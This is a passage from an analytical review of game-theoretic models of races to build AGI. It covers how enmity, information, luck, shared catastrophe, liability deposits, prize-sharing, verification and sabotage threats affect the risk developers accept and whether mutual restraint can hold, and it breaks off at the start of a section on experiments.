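If every team knows every team's capability, only the gap Δ between the best two matters. To win, the second team must choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's level, s. Winning is then worth almost s − Δ to it, while losing is worth s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. The second team therefore has no reason to try as long as the leader keeps s at or below Δ/e. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, that limit is 0.3.

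These are the chances of catastrophe at an enmity of 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 2 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 33% | 83% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

The directions of the effects are more useful than the exact percentages, which are not forecasts because they depend on simple assumptions, such as a one-for-one trade-off between safety and speed. Risk falls as skill becomes more important and rises with enmity. Extra teams usually increase risk too, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 6, the risk is about 2 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to come first among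 five.

### Why information can add danger

Teams are safer when they know less, because a team that doesn't know its own strength or its rival's has to choose one safety level for every situation it might be in. When µ is 2, cutting corners usually wouldn't change whether that team wins. Once it knows that it is weak, or that its rival is just behind, it can cut corners in exactly the cases where doing so helps it win.

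The risk is often higher when teams know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. If each team knows only its own, a reckless team is itself weak and wins only when all the others are weak too. If teams know everyone's capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close, however capable they both are. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ at 10, the risk is 1.3 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 9.7 per cent when both capabilities are known.

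When enmity is low, the order can reverse, so that knowing both teams' capabilities is safer than each team knowing only its own. In the running example, with enmity at 0.25, two teams and µ at 1, the risk is zero if the teams know neither capability, 47 per cent if each knows only its own, and 23 per cent if each knows both. A team that knows it is well ahead no longer has to worry that its rival might be close, and at low enmity even a small lead is enough for it to be careful.

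In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to knowing nothing, because they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies that can test each other's released products know more, though firms still keep some capabilities private. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that restraint is harder to sustain when rivals take longer to see a firm's progress. Secrecy therefore looks safer in a model where each team chooses once than in one where rivals can respond. Armstrong and colleagues also accept that secrecy can undermine the trust teams need to reach an agreement. They would rather reduce enmity by sharing technology, agreeing on common aims or merging projects.

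### Luck and lagging rivals

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If one of two states has a score k higher than the other's, its chance of winning is

1/(1 + exp(−mk)),

where m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.1, a state has about a 52 per cent chance of winning when m is 1 and more than a 99 per cent chance when m is 50. At low values of m, cutting corners buys little extra chance of victory, so both states are careful. Risk rises as leads become more decisive, at least when states don't know each other's capabilities. When they do, Emery-Xu and colleagues prove only that risk is higher at the decisive extreme than at the random one.

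Luck also changes the result about information. In their main illustration, with an enmity of 0.9, the race is more dangerous when developers know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own if m is above about 6, and safer if m is below that. The earlier warning about too much information therefore applies mainly to bitter rivals in races that a small lead can settle. It's hard to say which kind of race AGI is. A developer that expects a few months' lead to bring lasting dominance will behave as if m were high, even if that expectation is wrong.

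Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the model with some Cold War races. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and might have hundreds by 1959. The United States built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 such missiles while the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have slowed the Americans down. By contrast, South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme, and rivals who did not know about it had no reason to speed up. The model can describe these cases, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and others might fit it less well.

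A variant of the model also counts the loser's precautions, since both sides may run dangerous tests before either finishes. If the loser's safety matters as much as the winner's, each side's precautions put it at a disadvantage in the race, while its rival's carelessness partly undoes their benefit. With two states that know nothing about capabilities, an enmity of 1, µ at 1 and no luck, counting both sides' safety equally raises the chance of catastrophe from 50 to 75 per cent.

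In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model states that can wait and learn to use a technology more safely. A state that is far behind, or that doesn't much mind losing, holds back until it catches up. But if the rivals are bitter enemies and the state behind is fairly capable, it may gamble on a technology it doesn't yet understand. Catching up can then make the race safer, because the state knows enough to compete without taking such a large risk. So in this model a close race isn't always the most dangerous kind, and a leader can't assume that a rival that falls behind will give up.

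Their model also shows how safety research can backfire. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state can deploy a modest system with a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe or a powerful one with a 20 per cent risk, and chooses the modest one. Researchers then cut the powerful system's risk to 10 per cent, low enough to tempt the state to deploy it. The world's risk doubles from 5 to 10 per cent, even though the powerful system is safer than before. If the researchers could cut that system's risk to 3 per cent, everyone would be better off even if the state switched. This worry is narrower than Cappelen and colleagues' argument that safety work leads to a worse disaster, because it depends on the state's choice between the two systems and disappears once the powerful one is safe enough.

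### How careless behaviour spreads

Developers may also copy whatever seems to be working for others. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a population of developers who do this. Unsafe developers work v times as fast as safe ones but have a probability p of a setback that wipes out their winnings. In a short race for a large prize, two safe developers each average half a prize in the time a safe race takes. Two unsafe ones each average v/2 in the same time, if they avoid a setback. Both would do better by being safe when

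1/2 > (1 − p)v/2, or p > 1 − 1/v.

Unsafe behaviour can spread even above that level of risk, because an unsafe developer beats a safe one to the whole prize. Take a developer that is equally likely to meet either kind. If it is safe, it averages a quarter of a prize, which is half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If it is unsafe, it averages 3v(1 − p)/4. Being safe therefore pays better only when

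p > 1 − 1/(3v).

If cutting corners makes developers one and a half times as fast, the two lines are at 33 and 78 per cent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where everyone would be better off being safe but unsafe behaviour takes over. They think regulation is useful there. Above 78 per cent, developers choose safety without regulation, and below 33 per cent, the group does better by cutting corners. In races long enough for income along the way to matter more than the final prize, safe developers do much better, and in the model it can even be better to encourage more risk.

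The 33 per cent threshold is a poor guide to catastrophic risk. Developers in this model lose only what they have won when a setback occurs, so a group could accept a 30 per cent chance of one and still expect to gain. Han and colleagues report similar results when the setback hits all the racers, but their measure of welfare still leaves out everyone else a catastrophe might kill.

In a later game of the same kind, from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), developers can have reason to stay unsafe even when disaster is likely. Two safe developers get 59 points each. If only one is safe, it gets 5.4 and its unsafe rival gets 121.6 if it escapes disaster. A developer facing a safe rival therefore gains by being unsafe until the risk of disaster reaches about 51.5 per cent. Once both are unsafe, neither gains by becoming safe alone unless the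 risk is above 92.1 per cent.

### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

In most of these models, each developer wants to win and ignores some of the harm that its haste does to others. Gan (2026) tries to separate these two pressures in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three AI companies decide how much of their computing power to put into making their systems more capable. The dangerous period starts with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing companies get through it in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1 per cent.

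Gan then removes the two pressures one at a time. Each one's share of the difference in risk depends on which is removed first, but averaged over both orders, the contest for the prize accounts for 65 per cent. If the racing companies' chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest accounts for 44 per cent. In this model, taking away the prize would therefore greatly reduce the risk, but so would making companies take into account the danger they create for one another.

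The figures depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the companies race at the assumed speed. At that speed, another month's delay would lower the total hazard by 0.083. Impatience and indifference to rivals' losses would explain forgoing a reduction of at most about 0.0075, so in the model the contest accounts for the rest. This shows how strong the contest would have to be to produce such a race, but not that real companies are racing that hard or that nothing else is hurrying them.

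### When the size of the catastrophe drops out

In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams are more careful when a catastrophe would be worse. If D rises from 10 to 20 in the running example, enmity falls from 0.25 to about 0.14. With µ at 1 and two teams that know each other's capabilities, the chance of catastrophe falls from 23 to 13 per cent. The teams respond to D because each can reduce the risk by being more careful.

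*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which David Tan published in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, reaches the opposite result. Two players each decide whether to deploy AGI, and going first costs an investment, I. The loser gets no share of the prize but suffers the same catastrophe as the winner. L is zero, so a safe victory by the rival costs the loser nothing beyond the missed prize. The first player to deploy can expect

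(1 − q)W − qD − I,

and the other can expect −qD. A player that is deciding whether to lead or follow compares the two:

[(1 − q)W − qD − I] − [−qD] = (1 − q)W − I.

The catastrophe does not affect whether a player prefers to lead, because both players face the same chance of the same loss whichever of them deploys. A player prefers to lead when W is above I/(1 − q).

Deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the leader's expected value is above zero, which requires W to be more than (I + qD)/(1 − q). Tan calls the band between these two thresholds the suicide region, where a player deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. The band's width is the second threshold minus the first, or qD/(1 − q). (Tan's paper subtracts them the other way round, which would make the width negative, but it correctly concludes that the band widens as D grows.) The figures below use an I of 1 and a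 q of 20 per cent.

| | D = 20 | D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A player would rather lead than follow if W is above | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Deployment is worthwhile in itself if W is above | 6.25 | 26.25 |
| Width of the band | 5 | 25 |

Suppose W is 4 and D is 20. Leading has an expected value of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 20 − 1 = −1.8. Following is worth −4, so each player tries to deploy first, even though both would get zero if neither ever deployed.

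Even a leader that waited for the second threshold would be too hasty for the two players together, because it would count only its own loss. Someone who counted both players' losses would wait until W was above 11.25. Counting the rest of the world's losses would raise the threshold much further.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A government that does not launch a first strike can expect to survive, so the more terrible a nuclear war would be, the stronger its reason to hold back. Holding back does not protect an AGI developer if its rival goes ahead.

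### If the rival might wait

All of this depends on one assumption. If a player waits, its rival deploys anyway, at the same risk. To see how much depends on it, let r be the probability that the rival deploys when the player waits. Following is then worth −rqD, and leading is better only if

(1 − q)W − I > (1 − r)qD.

When r is 1, the right-hand side is zero and D drops out, as in Tan's model. When r is below 1, D affects the decision. With W at 4, I at 1 and q at 20 per cent, the left-hand side is 2.2. If D is 20, the player should lead only if it thinks its rival is more than 45 per cent likely to deploy. If D is 100, the threshold rises to 89 per cent. A larger catastrophe is therefore a stronger reason to wait whenever waiting might prevent it.

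Tan's model starts with a race already under way, so it takes the rival's acceleration as given. A RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon starts before the race and finds that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment is greater than the first-mover advantage. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, either firm can slow down, stop or start again at any time during the race, and the other can respond. A firm that pauses may benefit because its rival also wants to avoid disaster. If the hazard is high enough, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium.

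The assumption of equal risk also matters. A rival that has just seen the other side hold back may feel able to spend longer on safety. If its q then falls from 20 to 10 per cent, waiting halves the expected loss from catastrophe, and the size of that benefit depends on D. Tan allows safety to improve with time but derives the thresholds by comparing payoffs at a single moment, so the model doesn't determine how long either player should wait.

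Tan also argues that a smaller AI disaster would do little to slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs, for example through liability or prize-sharing. Tan reasons that such a disaster would only convince people that D is larger. But it might also convince them that q is higher, which, unlike D, does affect players' choices in this model. If q rose from 20 to 50 per cent, a player would prefer to lead only if W were above 2, rather than above 1.25. Tan's conclusion is right for players who are certain that their rivals will carry on regardless, but a disaster is one of the few things that might make each side think the other more likely to stop.

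### The case for going first

A developer may want to go first because it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Tan calls the extra incentive this creates the saviour premium:

(q of the rival − q of the developer) × D.

If the developer puts its own risk at 20 per cent and its rival's at 30, and D is 20, the premium is 2. This exceeds the investment of 1, so the developer would rather lead even if AGI brought it no profit. A larger potential catastrophe now gives the developer more reason to hurry, because it wants to keep the technology from a rival it considers less careful. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

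A careful developer can have a good argument for racing. If the rival really will deploy at a 30 per cent risk and the careful developer can deploy first at 20 per cent, racing lowers the risk by ten percentage points. Dropping out would leave the decision about when to deploy to whoever cares least about safety.

But going first helps only if it stops the rival from deploying later, or at least makes the rival's system safer. If the rival deploys anyway and the two risks are independent, the careful developer has raised the chance of at least one catastrophe from 30 per cent to 44 per cent (1 − 0.8 × 0.7).

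The beliefs behind the premium may also be wrong. When two developers each think their own risk is 20 per cent and the other's is 30, both have the same reason to hurry, but at most one of them is right. Each also has a motive to believe it is the more responsible one. If they hurry to keep AGI from a less careful rival, and this raises both risks to 40 per cent, each becomes less safe than it had thought the other was.

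Aschenbrenner gives another reason to get ahead, which is that a lead allows time for safety. The formula in *Racing to the Precipice* supports him up to a point. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead has an 80 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that is 0.8 ahead has a 20 per cent chance. It would be odd to ask a careful developer that already has a large lead to give it up.

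However, the lead in that formula is a lead in skill before anyone has cut corners, so a developer can't create it by doing less safety work. It could spend more on chips or hire better researchers, but so could its rival, and both might reach AGI sooner with neither further ahead. *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that a bitter rival that is falling behind may also start to gamble. The argument therefore works better as advice on how to use a lead than as a reason for everyone to seek one.

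### The unilateralist's curse

Even developers with good intentions can be dangerous together when any one of them can act alone. In 2016 Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five developers are each considering whether to release a system that is in fact unsafe. All of them would hold back if they knew, but each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging the system safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

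1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 per cent.

With ten developers it is 65 per cent. Nobody has become more careless, but more people have had an opportunity to make the mistake. The developer that goes first is likely to be the one with the most optimistic estimate of its own safety, which is a reason to distrust that estimate. (Tan uses the same term for a different effect, in which the players most worried about catastrophe and about their rivals are the quickest to deploy.)

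This result depends on the five making their errors independently. If they all relied on the same faulty test, they would tend to be wrong together, and the chance that at least one went ahead would be closer to 10 per cent. But if one did go ahead, the others probably would too, and none would be able to warn the rest.

A developer can partly protect itself by treating its rivals' caution as evidence. Suppose safe and unsafe systems are equally common, and each of five developers misjudges 10 per cent of either kind. If four call a design unsafe and the fifth calls it safe, and their judgements are independent, the odds are 729 to 1 that the fifth is wrong. Real developers know more about their own systems than outsiders do, so they needn't give every opinion equal weight. But if every rival with access to the same evidence has decided to wait, a developer needs more than its own confidence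 to justify proceeding.

They could also agree to act only if most of them judge a system safe. With five developers and the same 10 per cent error rate, the chance that at least three wrongly approve an unsafe system is less than 1 per cent. A majority is a better test than unanimity, which would block 41 per cent of safe systems because at least one developer misjudged them. But under a majority rule, a developer that loses the vote still believes its system is safe and could win a prize by releasing it. It will abide by the vote only if it cares enough about the agreement or expects the others to respond if it breaks it.

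## Formal models: when mutual restraint can hold

An agreement to hold back lasts only if each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), all at the US research organisation RAND, worked out when this would be the case for two countries.

### The line between the two games

In this model, two countries each choose either a normal pace or a faster one that takes resources away from safety. One of them is certain to build AGI. The first to build it gets A, and the other gets B. If either chooses the faster pace, both also lose c, which covers shared harms such as misalignment, misuse and war. If both choose the same pace, they have an even chance of coming first. If only one chooses the faster pace, the slower country's chance of coming first is x, which is less than one half.

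Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. If both countries keep to the normal pace, each can expect 60. A country that accelerates alone can expect 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 − c, or 76 − c. Accelerating therefore gains it 16 and costs it c. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If c is larger than the left-hand side, the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. With these figures, c must be above 16. The table shows what one country can expect when c is below 16 and when it is above.

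| | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the normal pace | 60 | 60 |
| This country accelerates alone | 66 | 46 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| The rival accelerates alone | 34 | 14 |

When c is 10, a country does better by accelerating, no matter what its rival does, but when c is 30, it does better by matching its rival's choice.

For a catastrophe that may not happen, c is roughly q × D. If q is 10 per cent, a c of 16 means a D of 160, which is only twice the difference between coming first and coming second. Someone who accepts that q, and thinks extinction would be more than twice as bad as losing the race instead of winning it, should therefore see a stag hunt here. (If haste guaranteed victory, x would be zero and the catastrophe would have to be more than five times as bad.)

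A stag hunt still requires trust. With these payoffs, a country should keep to the normal pace only if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is above 16/c, which is 80 per cent when c is 20 and 53 per cent when c is 30.

Abraham and colleagues also assume that c is the same whether one country races or both do, so a second racer adds nothing to the danger. They accept that this may be wrong, and the models in which close competition lowers safety suggest that a second racer often does add danger. Suppose one racing country lowers everyone's payoff by 30 and two lower it by 50. A country whose rival races would then get 14 by holding back and 10 by racing, so restraint would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

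### Why repetition helps less than usual

Countries can revise their choices over time. Players who meet repeatedly can often cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each can punish the other later for cheating now. This threat fails if they know which round is the last. Neither can punish cheating in that round, so both cheat. They then have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and so on back to the first.

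AGI weakens the threat in another way, because a country that cheats and gets AGI in the same round has won before its rival can respond. Abraham and colleagues therefore give AGI a fixed chance of arriving in each round, here called h. Suppose both countries keep to the normal pace until one of them cheats, after which both accelerate for good. Let c be 10, which makes a single round a prisoner's dilemma, and ignore any income before AGI arrives. Keeping the agreement is worth 60. Cheating is worth 66 if AGI arrives in that round and 50 if it arrives later, so cheating pays only when

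66h + 50(1 − h) > 60,

or when h is above 62.5 per cent. At an h of 10 per cent, cheating is worth 51.6 and the agreement holds. Repetition has made restraint possible, but it gives least protection when AGI is closest.

Assuming a fixed h may be too optimistic. If h rises over time and both countries can predict when it will pass 62.5 per cent, each expects a race from then on. Neither then has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the agreement fails just as it does with a known last round. Some uncertainty about how close AGI is may therefore help sustain restraint.

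Income before AGI arrives also affects whether restraint holds. At an h of 10 per cent, the threat of punishment sustains restraint as long as c is above 1.6. If a country that accelerates alone also earns an extra 5 in each round without AGI, c has to be above 6.1. Abraham and colleagues find that restraint is easier to sustain when careful development pays well before AGI arrives, so governments could help by buying from careful developers.

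Another model gives less reason to rely on repetition. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a game played once, in which the United States and China sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring both the highest growth. Repeated play, AGI-based "wonder weapons" and the chance of a pre-emptive strike all make the competition worse. Cooperation may become possible only once Root adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology. In both models, a shared danger gives rivals a reason for restraint.

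### If neither side builds AGI

In the RAND model, someone always builds AGI, so restraint only makes it safer. Suppose instead that two rivals can each pause. If both do, nobody builds AGI and each gets zero. If only one builds it, the builder gains W from a safe AGI and the other loses L. Both lose D in a catastrophe. If both build, each has an even chance of being first, and only the first AGI matters.

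A rival that breaks a mutual pause can expect (1 − q)W − qD, and it gets zero by keeping the pause. A lone developer deciding whether to build AGI faces the same choice, so both should hold back when q is above the break-even probability, q* = W/(W + D). L doesn't affect this threshold, because the other rival can't win while it is paused.

Above q* the game is a stag hunt, so developers need assurance about their rivals more than they need punishments. How much assurance they need depends on q and L. If t is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing is the better choice when

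t[qD − (1 − q)W] > (1 − t)(1 − q)(W + L)/2.

The left-hand side is what a developer gains by pausing if its rival also pauses. The right-hand side is what it loses by pausing if its rival builds, because it gives up an even chance of coming first. The table gives the lowest t at which pausing makes sense, using invented payoffs of 1 for W and 9 for D, which put the break-even probability at 10 per cent.

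| q | Trust needed if L = 1 | Trust needed if L = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 81% | 90% |
| 15% | 63% | 77% |
| 20% | 44% | 62% |
| 30% | 26% | 41% |

Fear of losing can't turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can make restraint much harder to achieve. An agreement is also fragile when q is only slightly above q*, and extra rivals make it more fragile. If a developer has five rivals who decide independently and needs to be 81 per cent sure that none will build, it must be about 96 per cent sure that each one will refrain.

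### How much does the winner take?

All these results depend on how much better it is to come first than second. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree with one another about the size of this advantage and about how to keep a race stable. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the essays.

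One contributor, the political scientist James Fearon, argues that AGI would not free a country from fear of nuclear retaliation. To win safely, the country would have to destroy nearly all its rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop every missile that survived. Nobody could test such a plan realistically, and the rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Even a country that AGI had made far richer and stronger could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

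If Fearon is right, second place is much better than many models assume. Raising B from 20 to 60 in the RAND example halves the dividing line, from 16 to 8, so a smaller danger is enough to make restraint stable. But his argument covers only nuclear powers. A company could still lose its whole market, and a country without nuclear weapons would have no such protection.

Fearon is more worried that AGI would help small groups make weapons of mass destruction and undermine societies from within. If haste makes these harms more likely, they raise c and strengthen the case for restraint. If they would happen no matter how carefully countries built AGI, they give countries no reason to build it more slowly, though they may be a reason not to build it at all.

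Coming second may even be an advantage if latecomers can learn from the leader's work. Abraham and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it out of their model. If B were larger than A, neither country would gain by accelerating. Abraham and colleagues also cite evidence that the United States may be focusing on building the most advanced models while China focuses on spreading their use. Countries with different aims may have less to gain by beating each other to AGI.

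However, leaders act on what they believe about AGI, and they may not accept Fearon's argument. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on these beliefs. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage may race or attack just as readily as one that is right.

### When rivals disagree about the danger

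The RAND model and the pause game both assume that the rivals agree on the danger. If they disagree, the more optimistic developer can start a race. Suppose W and L are 1 and D is 9, but one developer puts q at 20 per cent and the other at 5 per cent. The second developer expects to gain 0.5 by building while its rival pauses, so it will build. If the first developer knows this, it expects −2.6 from pausing and −1.8 from building, so it builds too, although it thinks a mutual pause would be better for both.

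Not knowing what a rival believes is less damaging. Suppose the first developer thinks there is an even chance that its rival shares its 20 per cent estimate. It needs to be 44 per cent sure that the rival will pause, which is possible if a rival who shares its estimate is at least 89 per cent likely to pause.

New evidence can therefore help even if it doesn't change anyone's payoffs. If independent tests convince both developers that q is 20 per cent, a race that one of them wants becomes a stag hunt. Each must also know that the other has seen the evidence and believes it, so a result they discussed together would be more useful than private warnings to each company.

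### Seeing whether a rival has paused

A developer can't easily trust that its rivals have paused if it can't observe them. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain why traditional arms control is a poor fit for AI. Nuclear programmes need distinctive facilities, but military and civilian AI often use the same technology. To learn what a country was doing with its AI, inspectors would have to examine its military and commercial secrets.

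Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. Companies would join because governments might pay more for approved systems and shut unapproved ones out of valuable markets. This could calm fears about weapons, but a civilian AGI can also be misaligned, so the cartel would still need a way to tell whether a member had stopped working on AGI.

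*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* suggests monitoring computing hardware, requiring independent safety audits and making developers show how their systems work inside. According to Abraham and colleagues, Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* is among the papers that go further and recommend an international body that has real-time access to the most advanced models and can penalise cheating. Governments may resist this because the access that exposes cheating could also help a rival copy the model.

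Monitoring also has to become faster as AGI approaches. In the repeated game with c at 10, when AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, the agreement holds even if a country can accelerate unnoticed for up to nine rounds. At 30 per cent the limit is two rounds, and at 50 per cent it is one. An annual inspection might be enough while AGI is distant but nearly useless when it is close.

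David Tan's model in *Strategic Preemption* has a similar weakness. While reliable monitoring shows that a rival is still far from AGI, the leader can take its time. But once monitoring shows that the leader is close, the country behind may deploy an unsafe system rather than accept defeat. Tan proposes combining monitoring with a promise to share the prize.

Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open race might be safer than a slow and secretive one, because she thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when states may misjudge each other. Miles Brundage, a fellow contributor, thinks speed itself is dangerous because companies and countries cut corners to keep up. Kreps's argument is about avoiding war and does little to address Brundage's worry about accidents. The openness she wants would help at any speed, but rivals who are racing hard have more reason to hide what they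 are doing.

### Liability and prize-sharing

Verification lets each side see what the other is doing, but it doesn't change what either gains by winning. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs.

The first is liability. A developer would have to deposit money with an independent custodian before deploying AGI, and would lose it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. The rival pays no deposit, so this cost doesn't cancel out as the shared loss D does.

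In the earlier example of Tan's model, the investment I is 1, q is 20 per cent and D is 20. A player would rather lead than follow once W is above 1.25. With a deposit of P, Tan's formula raises that threshold to

(I + qP)/(1 − q).

A deposit of 20 raises it to 6.25, where deployment becomes worthwhile for the leader. A deposit of 40 raises it to 11.25, where deployment becomes worthwhile for both players together. Tan writes that eliminating the suicide region requires a deposit of 2D, or 40 here. By the paper's definition of that region, a deposit of D, or 20, is enough, though only 2D makes the leader account for both players' losses.

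The formula also differs from the scheme in that the developer loses its deposit only if its AGI turns out to be misaligned, which has a 20 per cent chance. Under the scheme, a developer that deploys without a certificate is certain to lose the deposit, so a deposit of 8 would deter it as much as one of 40 does in the formula.

Even so, as Tan accepts, no developer could deposit a sum proportionate to the loss of humanity. Smaller deposits would still discourage some reckless deployments, especially those that risk severe but survivable damage. A developer that expects AGI to make it dominant might treat the deposit as the price of winning. Certificates protect people only if the tests behind them can detect misalignment.

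Tan's other proposal is a windfall clause, under which the winner gives the loser a share of its gains. If that share is S, a player prefers to lead only when W is above

I/[(1 − 2S)(1 − q)].

With the same figures, a share of 25 per cent raises the threshold from 1.25 to 2.5, and a share of 40 per cent raises it to 6.25. The suicide region disappears at about 44 per cent. If the catastrophe is worse, the split has to be closer to equal to remove the region. With D at 100 instead of 20, the share has to be about 49 per cent.

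If the gains were split exactly equally, each player would rather let the other build even a perfectly safe AGI, because the leader alone pays for the investment. The players would need to share the costs too. Enforcing the split would be harder still, since a winner with overwhelming power could keep everything. A promise to share is easier to believe if Fearon is right that no winner could dominate a nuclear-armed rival, but the losers would then need it less.

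### A matchmaker that charges for speed

A deposit needs an authority that can collect it, and no such authority stands above the United States and China. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a scheme that AI companies would join voluntarily. (A Pigouvian tax charges people for the harm they do to others.)

An intermediary would help pairs of companies that don't compete directly share computing power, data and discoveries. Companies seldom make such deals now, because it takes a lot of work to find a good match, agree on who owns what and check that the other side keeps its word. The intermediary would do this work for a fee equal to the extra expected harm from the faster progress. It would spend the money on safety research and exclude companies that secretly made deals without it.

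Kapelko shows that the suicide region in Tan's model eventually closes if the fees fund only safety, but a company might deploy before then. When safety research starts slowly, doubling the number of deals shortens the wait by only about 29 per cent.

The scheme can also make the race worse. Some safety research makes AI more capable, so part of the money may speed up AI development. In Kapelko's simpler calculation, if that share exceeds a certain level, safety can't catch up however many deals are added. Under stricter assumptions, expanding the scheme without limit backfires if even a little of the money advances capabilities. Kapelko would fund only projects whose results, by one measure, don't closely follow general improvements in AI. Government AGI programmes could ignore the intermediary.

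The fee is another weakness. Kapelko assumes that large companies would gain far more from a deal than they paid for it. But the fee rises in proportion to D, and a bigger deal raises the fee as much as the gain. Suppose safety research reduces q at half the rate at which the value of AGI grows. Two companies then benefit from joining only if their AGI projects are together worth more than qD. At a q of 10 per cent, two projects worth $1 trillion each would benefit only if D were below $20 trillion, which is less than a fifth of the world's annual output. If D were the loss of humanity, no company would pay a fee that covered the harm, so the fee would have to leave most of it uncovered for any company to join.

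### Threats of sabotage

States may also try to restrain each other without any agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, under which a state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because it expects retaliation. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) is a commentary that assesses the proposal.

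The threat of sabotage makes acceleration less rewarding. Suppose it halves the advantage from accelerating in the RAND example, so that the cautious country's chance of winning rises from 30 to 40 per cent. The value of c above which restraint is stable then falls from 16 to 8, so a danger that was previously too small to sustain restraint may now be large enough.

Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, but sabotage has to come before AGI arrives, when a rival's intentions may be unclear. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rival has a 10 per cent chance of secretly rushing to build AGI in any year. Spies detect 90 per cent of real attempts, but they also raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without an attempt. Half of all alarms would then be false. A state that acted on every alarm would sabotage a rival that was holding back as often as one that was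 racing, so the rival would have much less reason to hold back.

Mueller points out that it is hard to prove who was behind a cyberattack, an assassination or covert sabotage. If the victim can't tell, it can't credibly threaten to retaliate, so attacks become more tempting. If it blames the wrong country, the attack may start a war that neither side wanted. States can protect themselves by hardening and hiding their AGI facilities, but this weakens the threat MAIM depends on and makes a genuine pause harder to see. Even if sabotage stops both sides from winning, it may not produce the safety research that would make AGI less dangerous.

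### Making second place safer

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, develop the idea of resilience for the United States. They argue that the danger of an all-out race comes from the expectation that the first country to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Under their strategy, the United States would prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons and make its AI industry harder to disrupt, so that it could cope with coming second.

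In the RAND model, this raises B, which makes restraint easier without a treaty or inspections. A country can do it alone and keep most of the benefit even if its rival cheats. However, Frelinger and Mueller do not try to slow AI development, and better defences against another country's weapons would not make a misaligned AGI safe. A rival may also speed up if it mistakes defensive preparations for preparations for an attack, so even resilience works better when each side can see what the other is building.

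## Experiments and simulation games: how people act under a shared threat

The formal models assume that players work out what serves them best and then do it. Experiments can test whether real people behave this way, at least for small sums of money. The closest experiments come from research on climate change. In these, everyone in a group loses unless the members together pay enough to prevent the loss.

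### Paying to prevent a shared loss

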